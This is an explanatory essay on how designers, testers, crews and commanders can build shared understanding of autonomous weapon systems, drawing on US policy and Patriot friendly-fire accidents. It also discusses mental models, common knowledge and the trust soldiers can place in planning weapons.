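# Building shared understanding of autonomous weapon systems across units, contractors and commanders

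## Autonomous weapons, the people responsible for them and the meaning of trust

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a person to deal with one by one. No single person fully understands such a weapon. One company designs it, often with software from another. A government office buys it, testers try it out, a crew operates it, and a commander who may never have seen it work decides when to switch it on. If these people expect the weapon to do different things, it may attack something none of them intended.

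The definition above follows US policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition depends on the human's part in choosing targets, however simple or sophisticated the machine. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has picked. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of enemy aircraft does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition, so other countries may draw these lines differently.

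The American definition may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon (the US defence department) 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but no replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version is still the one to read.

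Analysts disagree about what the update should do. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for counting targeting software as a weapon itself, because the software increasingly picks the target and the drone only carries out the strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms, which people routinely confuse. Officials confuse them too. One told a reporter for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". That phrase does not appear in the directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A human "in the loop" usually means someone who picks each target, which the operator of an autonomous weapon does not have to do.

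### Supervising a weapon: an example

A hypothetical radar-guided gun protects an air base from missiles and drones. Its computer tracks everything that flies nearby and compares each track with a stored description of a threat: fast, low, heading for the base and sending no friendly identification signal. A switch selects one of two operating modes, which determine what the gun can do without a person's approval. In approval mode, a matching track appears on a screen, and the gun fires only if a sergeant presses a button. In automatic mode, the gun fires at every matching track unless the sergeant stops it. The same hardware is therefore semi-autonomous in approval mode and autonomous in automatic mode.

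In automatic mode, a form of supervisory control, the machine runs the engagement while a person monitors it and can intervene. Whether the person can intervene effectively depends on how much time and information they have. If the gun fires four seconds after a track appears, the sergeant has that long to notice, judge and act, and has only the radar picture that the computer has already used. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from witnesses before Congress about AI in targeting generally: it compresses the time available to intervene, so human approval may not amount to control.

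The gun is also brittle, meaning that it works reliably in the conditions its makers planned for but can fail abruptly outside them, often with no warning on the screen. Suppose testers tried it over open desert, against target drones flown from known directions. Those are its operating limits, the conditions in which testing has shown that it works as intended. The unit then moves to a base where friendly surveillance drones return low, fast and straight, some with a broken identification transmitter. Their tracks match the target description, and in automatic mode the gun fires. Under the Department of Defense directive, this is still a failure even though every component worked, because the listed causes of failure include faulty human-machine interaction and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, as well as jamming, decoys and coding errors.

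### Who knows what

Follow the gun from requirement to use, and the knowledge that would have prevented the accident turns up in pieces.

Staff officers first write down the threat that the gun must defeat. A programme office, the government team that buys a weapon and manages the contract, turns that description into specifications. Its people know what the armed forces asked for, what they gave up to save time or money, and which units have which version. The management of drone programmes is changing. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems.

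The designer works for a contractor, a company that builds, maintains or helps run the system for the armed forces. The designer knows why the threat description is worded as it is, and what the computer does when the radar loses a track for a second. A software supplier, often a different company, may know things the designer does not, such as which objects the recognition software confuses. The problem is greater with drones because, according to CSIS, each American manufacturer ships its own control software, which works only with that company's drones. A unit that buys from two makers therefore has two systems to learn.

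Testers know where the gun works, how it fails and which situations nobody has tried. The directive requires realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, and more testing when the system changes. Legal advisers must review the purchase, and any later modification, for consistency with the law of war. They need the testers' findings because they can hardly judge whether the gun distinguishes military from civilian aircraft without knowing how often it makes mistakes. At an operational headquarters, other lawyers advise the commander on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force.

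Trainers turn all this into lessons and drills, and they find out which parts crews get wrong. Under the directive, the armed services must certify operators' training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy". Crews also learn things that no manual contains, such as the false tracks that appear over a nearby motorway on hot afternoons. A crew may consist of several people who each see only part of the operation. According to CSIS, three to six people carry out a Ukrainian or Russian strike with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using the drone's own camera. Besides the pilot, there is typically someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

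Neighbouring units know where their own aircraft will be. The commander chooses the mode, and knows the purpose of the operation and how much risk it justifies. In the example, the drone squadron knows about the broken transmitters, the designer knows that the system treats a missing signal as evidence that a track is hostile, and the testers know they never flew such an approach. The commander orders automatic mode without having heard any of this.

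The Department of Defense directive gives Pentagon organisations duties for design, testing, training, legal review and command. It binds only the department, so suppliers' duties come from their contracts. It also sets no duty specifically for neighbouring units, though they may be the first to suffer from a mistake. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy defence secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. A supervised gun that defends a staffed base against sudden or massed attack by shooting at missiles and drones, not people, is exempt from this approval, although it must still pass testing and legal review.

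### Mental models, trust and reliance

Everyone in the chain has a mental model of the gun, a working idea of what it will do and why. The sergeant's might be "it recognises missiles". The designer's is closer to "it fires at fast, low, inbound tracks that send no friendly signal". The two models usually predict the same thing, so nobody notices the difference until a friendly drone with a failed transmitter returns fast and low, and the gun fires at it when the sergeant expected it not to.

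Shared understanding means that people in different roles have accurate and compatible mental models, and that each party knows the others hold them. The models need not be identical. A commander does not need the details of the radar, but the commander and the sergeant have to agree on what automatic mode will shoot at. Each party needs to know what the others know because people act on their assumptions about it. A drone squadron that wrongly assumes the gun crew have heard about the transmitters will not call to tell them.

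Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. A sergeant who distrusts the gun may still leave it in automatic mode because thirty drones are coming and there is no other way to stop them. Another may trust it fully but use approval mode because orders require it. An observer can record reliance directly but has to infer trust from answers to questions and from behaviour, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

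Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A crew with calibrated trust, if free to choose, would use automatic mode in the desert and go back to approval mode at the new base, at least until someone had dealt with the transmitters. Relying on the gun too much can lead to friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, while relying on it too little can lead the crew to switch it off when nothing else could save the base.

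Interpersonal trust is a willingness to depend on someone because of what one believes about their competence, intentions and values. An autonomous gun has no values for its crew to assess, so trusting it cannot mean quite the same thing. In practice, however, trust in the gun is hard to separate from trust in people, because few crews test the gun at its limits themselves. They rely on what testers, trainers and the contractor's technician tell them, so much of their apparent confidence in the gun is confidence in those people.

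Secrecy limits what these people can tell each other. A clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see classified information up to a certain level, which in the United States is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Under the need-to-know rule, the person's duties must also require the information. Some classified information belongs to a compartment, which even people with the required clearance can see only if they are individually admitted. Suppose the testers find that a certain enemy jammer blinds the gun, but what they know about the jammer belongs to a compartment. The sergeant has a Secret clearance and an obvious interest in the result, but cannot read it and may not know that it exists. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo that blames outdated classification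 and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission.

### Why the problem is pressing

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters for the drone efforts now scattered across the US armed services. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the timetable, which the planning team issued on 30 November:

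| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send implementation guidance to the forces; direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its work |

A new unified command needs legislation, though the planners wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act in time. The approved mission includes "integrating the Joint Force and industry" to build unmanned systems rapidly. Units, companies and commanders that have seldom worked together would therefore have about a year to start working as one organisation. Some crews will belong to career fields that the services are only now being told to set up.

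Oversight has not grown at the same pace. The Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops. He also questioned whether 90 days allowed enough time for analysis.

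The fullest recent account of what holds autonomous drones back is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. Steckler served as an Army aviation officer and interviewed experts in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, the defence industry and universities. The paper's first finding is that military AI in the United States still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that drones, though improving, need a good deal of work from their pilots.

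Many of the obstacles have little to do with software. Steckler blames entrenched cultural norms, slow political and bureaucratic processes and a weakened industrial base, and doubts that the United States can fix these quickly without a threat to its existence. A total war with a power such as China would lower most of these barriers, but the country would still lack substitutes for Chinese drone components and the factories to mass-produce drones. It would also have to redesign doctrine, force structure, training and supply to use the drones well, and might not have time to do so.

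That last item concerns shared understanding and bears on Steckler's recommendations. Testing, evaluation and oversight slow adoption, but Steckler advises modernising them rather than abolishing them, because careless fielding could endanger soldiers and put units off the technology: "Trust in AI systems will ultimately dictate the scale of their use." Steckler also wants feedback channels that reward candour. The evidence comes from interviews and one officer's experience, so it shows which obstacles informed people see, but not how much each one matters.

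CSIS puts more weight on speed and warns that indefinite caution carries its own risks. It still proposes to begin experimenting in American exercises and to build the software into training from the first day, because long use by the troops keeps such a system in line with how they fight. Both papers expect understanding to come from use and differ mainly on how much checking should come first.

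### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the public evidence about people working with autonomous weapons is American, and most of it comes from air defence, where there is long experience of using them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, on examples of autonomy that the US military had used for decades. She named Aegis destroyers, whose combat system can direct missiles against incoming threats, and the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. Long use of such weapons has led to research and investigations, above all into the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

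Little public information is available about newer weapons. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Even specialists struggle to establish what is in use abroad. CSIS states at one point that no country has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and at another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

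Air defence is a favourable case because the crew typically sit at a console with a working link to the weapon, the targets are aircraft and missiles, and the site seldom moves. Operators have no such link to a drone sent beyond radio range, and its software may change between missions. Findings about people, such as how crews come to rely too much on an automatic mode, probably carry over to other weapons better than findings about how often a particular machine fails.

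Applying the findings of American studies to other countries takes more care, because the chain of roles can be quite different. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drones, and its battle-management software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It grew one application at a time as the troops asked for more. Where developers take requests from the front, some of the gaps between designer and crew that the American studies describe may be smaller, though nobody appears to have published a measurement.

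## Deciding what each person has to understand

On 2 April 2003, near Karbala in central Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the accident to a five-word order that had a greater effect than the officer who gave it intended. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied the 2003 shootdowns at the Army's request.

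A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and a set of launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement, so crews used automatic mode against them. Hawley's main objection to automatic mode is that once it is on, operators have few points at which they can influence what the computer does.

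About ten days before White's death, a Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen aboard. Commanders wanted targets double-checked before anyone fired again, so the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director, who was running the air battle from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare for an engagement, but they were in automatic mode with a hostile track, and only the launchers' standby status kept them from firing. The first available launcher fired. This type of Patriot interceptor destroys its target by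 hitting it, and its own seeker steers it near the end of its flight. With no ballistic missile to detect, the seeker locked on to White's aircraft.

Battalion headquarters and the batteries did not share the knowledge that, in the batteries' current mode, making a launcher ready would fire it. Hawley leaves open whether the director never knew the mode or forgot it under pressure. A person who never knew needs to be told, while one who forgot needs a reminder in view when giving the order. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight.

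US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. According to the official summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which labelled its flight path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. Each report seemed to confirm the others, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how operators could confuse a plane with something much faster. A spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

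The two accounts may describe parts of the same event. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that Patriot radars could generate false missile tracks when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. If that happened near Karbala, the operators were following a real jet and a false missile track at once. The Army's investigation reports are classified, so the question remains open. It matters here because the accounts point to different failures. In Hawley's account, headquarters and the batteries expected different things from an order, while in Central Command's, everyone shared the same mistaken belief.

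Sources also disagree about Patriot's friendly-fire rate in that war because they count different incidents. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent friendly fire. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Central Command also gave a figure of nine missiles during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, by including a case in which the Patriot was the victim. Its radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, though nobody was hurt. With so few events, neither percentage is much of a guide to any other weapon.

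### Six facts that everyone needs

Most knowledge about a weapon can stay with specialists. A fact has to be common to everyone when one person acts on it and others bear the result. Radar frequencies fail that test, but the operating mode passes it. Applying the test to the Patriot cases yields six questions that everyone with a part in the operation should answer in the same way:

- Which mode is the weapon in now?
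- What will each order cause it to do?
- Under what conditions has testing shown that it works?
- Which failures do testers, crews or engineers already know about?
- Who can stop it, how, and until what moment?
- Which version of the software is it running?

Anyone who needs to know the effect of an order also needs to know the mode, because the same words can have different results in different modes. This problem also occurs in systems that aren't weapons. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* switched the ship's navigation system to a backup mode in which several stations could take over the steering. Ding recounts that the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The ship turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Newer weapons with more modes than Patriot's two create more chances for the same confusion.

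An earlier Patriot accident shows why limits, failures and software versions matter. In 1991 a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error made the system's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. According to Ding, technical specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they wrongly doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. A crew would have needed to know how many hours the computer could safely run, what went wrong after that, and whether its software had the correction.

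The Tornado shootdown also involved a known type of failure. The Patriot system classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Central Command found that the plane's identification transponder had failed and that the Patriot crew fired in what they took to be self-defence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but Hawley found that this knowledge never reached operator training or the units' written procedures, where crews could have used it.

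Knowing who can stop a weapon means knowing who has the authority, who has the means and how long they have. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Authority can also change during a campaign. After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' permission to fire on their own judgement, even in self-defence. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for CNA, a research centre that serves the US Navy, lists many questions to settle before anyone uses an autonomous system. One is whether the commander would be notified if higher authority had overridden a switch meant to disable the weapon.

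The software question is harder for systems that learn. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system might overwrite part of its own software after exposure to new data, in which case testers would have to repeat their work. Besides the factory version number, people would need to know when such a weapon last learned something and whether anyone had tested it since.

### What each role needs beyond the common facts

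In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that how deeply people must understand an autonomous system should depend on their responsibilities. The commander who authorises it needs to know it intimately, while senior leaders need a summary of its main decision points and mission limits. Stumborg and colleagues ask more of everyone. Their questions include whether "all commanders and users" can tell the main types of machine learning apart, and whether they can recognise data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the examples a system learns from. That is reasonable to expect of a specialist crew, but a general responsible for dozens of systems could hardly keep up.

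The division below follows Devitt's principle and draws on the accidents and CNA's questions. A designer at a factory has to know which modes crews use in practice, but not which mode a system is in from hour to hour.

| Role | Also has to understand | Can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Which units have which version; which requirements it gave up; what the supplier must disclose | Tactics at a particular site |
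| Designer and software supplier | How crews really use the weapon, including long running times and improvised procedures | The plan of the operation |
| Testers | The conditions that units expect to meet; every change since the last trial | Day-to-day command arrangements |
| Legal advisers | How the weapon tells lawful targets from others, how often it errs, and how long a person has to intervene | The code behind the classification |
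| Trainers | Where the weapon's behaviour differs from what operators expect | Contract terms |
| Crew | How the weapon classifies a track; how to check the result against other information; signs that it is leaving its operating limits | Design alternatives |
| Neighbouring units | The area the weapon covers; what makes a friendly aircraft look hostile to it; whom to call when identification equipment fails | Its internal workings |
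| Commander who authorises use | What the weapon will do to the traffic likely to be present, in each mode; the risk to friends and civilians | Console procedures |
| Senior commander | The main decision points, the mission limits and the risk that subordinates have accepted | Most technical detail |

The designer's row is easy to overlook because knowledge usually passes from manufacturers to units in the field. Commanders improvised the standby arrangement of 2003 during a war, and an engineer who heard about it could have pointed out that it left only one step between the system and a launch. Crews may need more technical knowledge as automation increases. Hawley explains that operators have to intervene in the situations the machine handles worst, and they can do so sensibly only if they understand how its algorithms lead to its actions.

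Neighbouring units depend on a weapon they neither own nor control. Ding quotes a pilot who said after the F-16 incident that aircrews "had no idea where the Patriots were", although Patriot radars regularly locked on to their aircraft. Lawyers may need help with the technical side. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether technical and procurement officials have double-checked that each legal review rests on a sound understanding of the system.

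### Identical or compatible mental models

An armed force could try to give everyone the same mental model instead. People with the same model can replace each other if a team leader dies or a subordinate loses contact, and they need fewer words to coordinate. But the training would take a long time, and much of it would be wasted on people who never use a console. And if the designer, the tester and the sergeant all picture the weapon in exactly the same way, none of them is likely to notice what the picture leaves out.

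Compatible models avoid most of this burden. Two people's models are compatible if they predict the same behaviour from the weapon wherever one person depends on the other. The tactical director could think of standby as a safety catch, while an engineer thought of it as a value in a computer's memory. That difference would be harmless as long as both expected a launch when the value changed in automatic mode. The sensible aim is therefore for everyone to give the same answers to the six common questions and have compatible models of everything else. For autonomous weapons, this conclusion comes from accidents rather than from trials comparing the two approaches.

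Even compatible models fail if people use the same label for different things. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In one reconstruction that Ding discusses, the ship's Aegis combat system had automatically changed the airliner's track number. By the time the crew asked about the old number, it belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. This would explain why several of them reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. They may instead have misread its falling distance from the ship as falling altitude.

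The first subject on CNA's list is common terms, including words as basic as "autonomy", "automatic" and "wartime status". Shared definitions matter even more in a coalition, because an allied headquarters may take "automatic" to mean a different degree of human approval than the crew does.

### Knowing what the others know

If everyone at headquarters and in the batteries had known on 2 April that the system was in automatic mode, the fact would have been what logicians call mutual knowledge, meaning that each member of the group knew it. That would still not have settled how the batteries should respond to "ready". A battery officer who believed that the director knew the mode would take the word as a decision to fire and obey, while one who suspected that the director had forgotten would call back and ask.

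Common knowledge is stronger than mutual knowledge, which requires only that everyone in the group knows a fact. For common knowledge, everyone must also know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E*p* means "everyone in the group knows *p*", common knowledge requires E*p*, EE*p*, EEE*p* and every longer string.

Messages over an unreliable radio cannot produce common knowledge. Suppose headquarters announces the mode and a battery acknowledges. The battery cannot be sure that its acknowledgement arrived, so headquarters confirms it, but then headquarters cannot be sure that the confirmation arrived. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one cannot be sure that it was received. People come much closer to common knowledge when they hear the announcement together, in one room or on one open channel, and can tell that the others have heard it.

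In practice, a unit needs only the first few steps. Headquarters should know the mode, and the batteries should know that headquarters knows it. If headquarters also knows that the batteries know this, it can give a short order and expect them to act on it without asking questions.

The US Army already has procedures for this. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, describe two. In a confirmation briefing, subordinate commanders restate the mission and their superior's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out, including the risks, the timing and the coordination with neighbouring units. The superior learns what they have understood and can correct mistakes before the operation begins.

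Both procedures check whether understanding has passed down the chain of command. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the people at the top were the ones who did not understand what the weapon would do. Crews should therefore also tell the commander what an autonomous weapon is set to do. In the shootdown, repeating "launchers to ready" would have confirmed only that the battery had heard the order. If the battery had instead answered that its launchers would fire on the current track as soon as they were ready, the director could have stopped it.

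Madison and colleagues illustrate the value of briefings with the battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, when an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit. They blame the confusion partly on units relying on radio without meeting face to face. This is one case with many possible causes, and they do not measure how much briefings help. The briefings they describe are also between military commanders, so a contractor's technician might never hear them.

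### The odds that everyone is right

Even a well-prepared group is less likely to hold a common understanding than its individual members' scores suggest. Suppose that six people each have a 95 per cent chance of holding the right model of the weapon. If their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely, the chance that all six are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

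In about one case in four, then, at least one of them is wrong. For the whole group to have a 95 per cent chance of being right, each person would need to be right about 99.1 per cent of the time. If the 95 per cent applies to each of the six common facts separately, there are 36 chances to be wrong, and the probability that everybody has everything right drops to about 16 per cent.

Errors are seldom independent, however, because people learn from the same instructors, manuals and simulators. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the course teaches something false and misleads all six. If their other mistakes are independent and each person is still right 95 per cent of the time overall, shared training raises the chance that all six are right to about 90 per cent.

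The faulty course has also made it far more likely that all six people will be wrong together. This would happen about once in 64 million cases if their errors were independent, but with the faulty course it happens about once in 25. It is dangerous because when everyone shares a mistake, there is no disagreement to bring it to light. Something like this happened to the Patriot force, whose crews had all gone through training that left out the known classification errors. Similarly, in Central Command's account of the two batteries, the operators treated their reports as independent confirmation, although they had similar radars and training and may have been looking at errors with a common cause.

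The percentages are illustrative and don't measure real crews, but they suggest that at least one person who checks the group's understanding should have learned about the weapon from a different source, such as the test team.

### Putting the understanding on record

Crews rotate and commanders change posts, so someone has to write down what they have agreed. Western forces already do some of this through mission command, in which commanders set out the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risk they accept, and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. The commander's intent and the orders that follow from it serve as the record. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares the principles of mission command across several forces. NATO, Australia, the United States, Britain and Canada all include shared or mutual understanding, but New Zealand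 does not.

This kind of understanding covers the mission's problem, surroundings, purpose and risks. People can share an excellent understanding of these without knowing which software their weapon runs. Mission command also relies on subordinates to interpret an order in light of its purpose. A human gunner who understood that the director only wanted to prepare could have held fire, but a launcher in automatic mode could not interpret the order that way.

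Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless want to extend mission command to machines. Debates about autonomous weapons have long centred on meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight by a person who can intervene. They argue that this wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on communication links that an enemy can jam. They propose meaningful human command, under which a machine would act on its own within the limits of a commander's intent. They accept that shared understanding applies to machines only in some circumstances, and they illustrate their proposal with a fictional scenario, not a trial.

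Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist in Australia, introduced the term "meaningful human command" for a more contractual idea. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. In an advance control directive, a commander would decide beforehand what an autonomous system may do when nobody can supervise it. The commander would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, slowing fast events and speeding up slow ones to a pace people can follow.

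Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the signed document:

1. the system's capabilities and vulnerabilities
2. the conditions in which it will operate
3. the missions it may carry out, and their limits
4. the legal and other rules that govern it
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
6. the division of responsibility between manufacturer, commander and subordinates
7. safety procedures
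8. plans for damaged equipment
9. records for review afterwards

Unlike mission command, such a directive would put the manufacturer's knowledge and the commander's decision in one place. It would suit a drone beyond radio range better than a Patriot battery, whose crew can still intervene. The list does not explicitly include the software version or the effect of each order, so a force that adopted it should add both.

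The medical precedent is also discouraging. Devitt reports a wealth of evidence that care directives fail to influence the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways patients did not foresee, and warns armed forces to take this seriously. The people around a machine can change their procedures in ways a directive did not foresee, even though the machine, unlike a patient, has no wishes that could change and its makers can restrict what it does. A directive signed before the invasion of Iraq could not have covered the standby arrangement, which was only days old when White died. Australia, whose control system for weapons Devitt uses as an example, has not adopted the idea.

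A less ambitious approach is to use a checklist. Stumborg and colleagues collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, written by both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and reduced them to 565 questions. Engineers can turn each question into a requirement, and commanders can use the questions to assess risk before an operation. The requirements are valuable because contractors have to meet a specification but have no obligation to follow a commander's intent.

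The list's length is a drawback because each commander has to choose among the questions. The researchers deliberately did not rank them, since their importance depends on the operation. Some questions are also easy to answer yes to without checking. An officer can sincerely believe that "all commanders and users know the technical limitations" of a weapon without having asked any of them. Devitt similarly worries about decisions becoming a box-ticking ritual.

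These methods work best together. A checklist can help the people writing a directive find what they have forgotten, and the directive can record operating limits, known failures and who has the authority to stop the weapon. The weapon's current mode changes too quickly for any document, so it should appear on a display that headquarters and the crew can both see, and in the wording of any order whose effect depends on it.

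## What kind of trust an autonomous weapon requires

The facts everyone needs, such as the operating mode and the effect of an order, help people predict what a weapon will do. Prediction is harder when the weapon makes its own plans. If nobody can predict how it will act, its crew needs another reason to rely on it.

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that soldiers currently have no way to develop trust in certain autonomous weapons. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, limit the argument to machines that select and engage targets without an operator, respond to changes in context and make plans that go beyond an immediate goal. The hypothetical gun at the air base is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but the argument does not cover it because it does no such planning. A drone would qualify if its crew told it to destroy a missile launcher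 somewhere in a valley and left it to work out the route, the search pattern and the moment of attack. It would not need to learn from experience.

Patriot's automatic mode is closer to what Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) calls automation, in which a system applies clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data. Experience with Patriot is therefore a poor guide to whether crews could trust the drone.

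### More autonomy, less trust

Roff and Danks's argument has six premises:

1. Soldiers must be able to trust whatever and whomever they depend on in battle.
2. "Thin" trust comes from knowing *what* the other will do, and works only in familiar situations.
3. "Thick" trust comes from knowing *why* the other acts, and extends to new situations.
4. Equipment needs only thin trust. Comrades need thick trust, because battles change quickly and training cannot cover every situation.
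5. A planning weapon can behave unexpectedly even in familiar situations, so soldiers cannot have thin trust in it.
6. Soldiers do not know why it acts as it does, so they cannot have thick trust in it either.

Giving a weapon more autonomy can therefore reduce soldiers' trust in it. A soldier trusts a rifle because it fires when someone pulls the trigger. When crossing a street under fire, the soldier trusts the comrade providing cover, because that comrade wants the squad to survive and will act sensibly if the enemy appears somewhere unexpected. The drone in the valley is less predictable than the rifle and harder for the soldier to understand than the comrade.

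In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks illustrates the fifth premise with a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person giving the order does not know how the robot will move through the room or what it will classify as hostile. An unexpected route may be harmless, but an unexpected classification could kill a civilian or someone on the robot's own side.

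The sixth premise has two parts. Human concepts such as belief and desire may not fit a machine, particularly one that learns. And even if a machine's designers understand its priorities, armed forces do not buy weapons or train soldiers in a way that passes this understanding on. Because institutions can change, Roff and Danks limit their conclusion to near-future weapons and current training, doctrine and practice.

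### Three remedies

Roff and Danks propose three ways to give soldiers the missing knowledge. One is for a unit to have a specialist handler, like the dog handler on a patrol. A dog handler learns over months what makes the dog hesitate or attack, and the rest of the patrol relies on the handler's judgement. Unlike dogs, weapons with the same software should behave alike, so a handler's experience with one would apply to all of them. But an update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight. The unit would also depend heavily on one person, who might be killed or posted elsewhere. Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting AI*, doubt that armed forces can leave AI to a few specialists, and expect almost everyone to need some understanding of it.

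The whole unit could instead train with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions, so that everyone sees it succeed and fail. This would build thin trust quickly but do less for thick trust, because low-stakes missions seldom include an enemy trying to deceive the weapon.

The most ambitious remedy is a new development and acquisition process that lets everyone involved understand the weapon and its uses. Future crews could learn which priorities the designers had chosen and object while there was still time to change them. It would also be the slowest, and classification and company secrets would hinder it. Roff and Danks suggest that armed forces may need all three remedies, but their slides report no trials of any.

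### Whether a machine can have values

Thick trust in a comrade depends partly on the comrade's values, and it is not obvious that a machine can have any. In the US Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it cannot, because computers do not feel regret, stand trial for war crimes or explain to grieving relatives why a son has died. He concludes that people have to make the moral decisions, though machines might carry them out. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) also argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents, because their coding restricts them.

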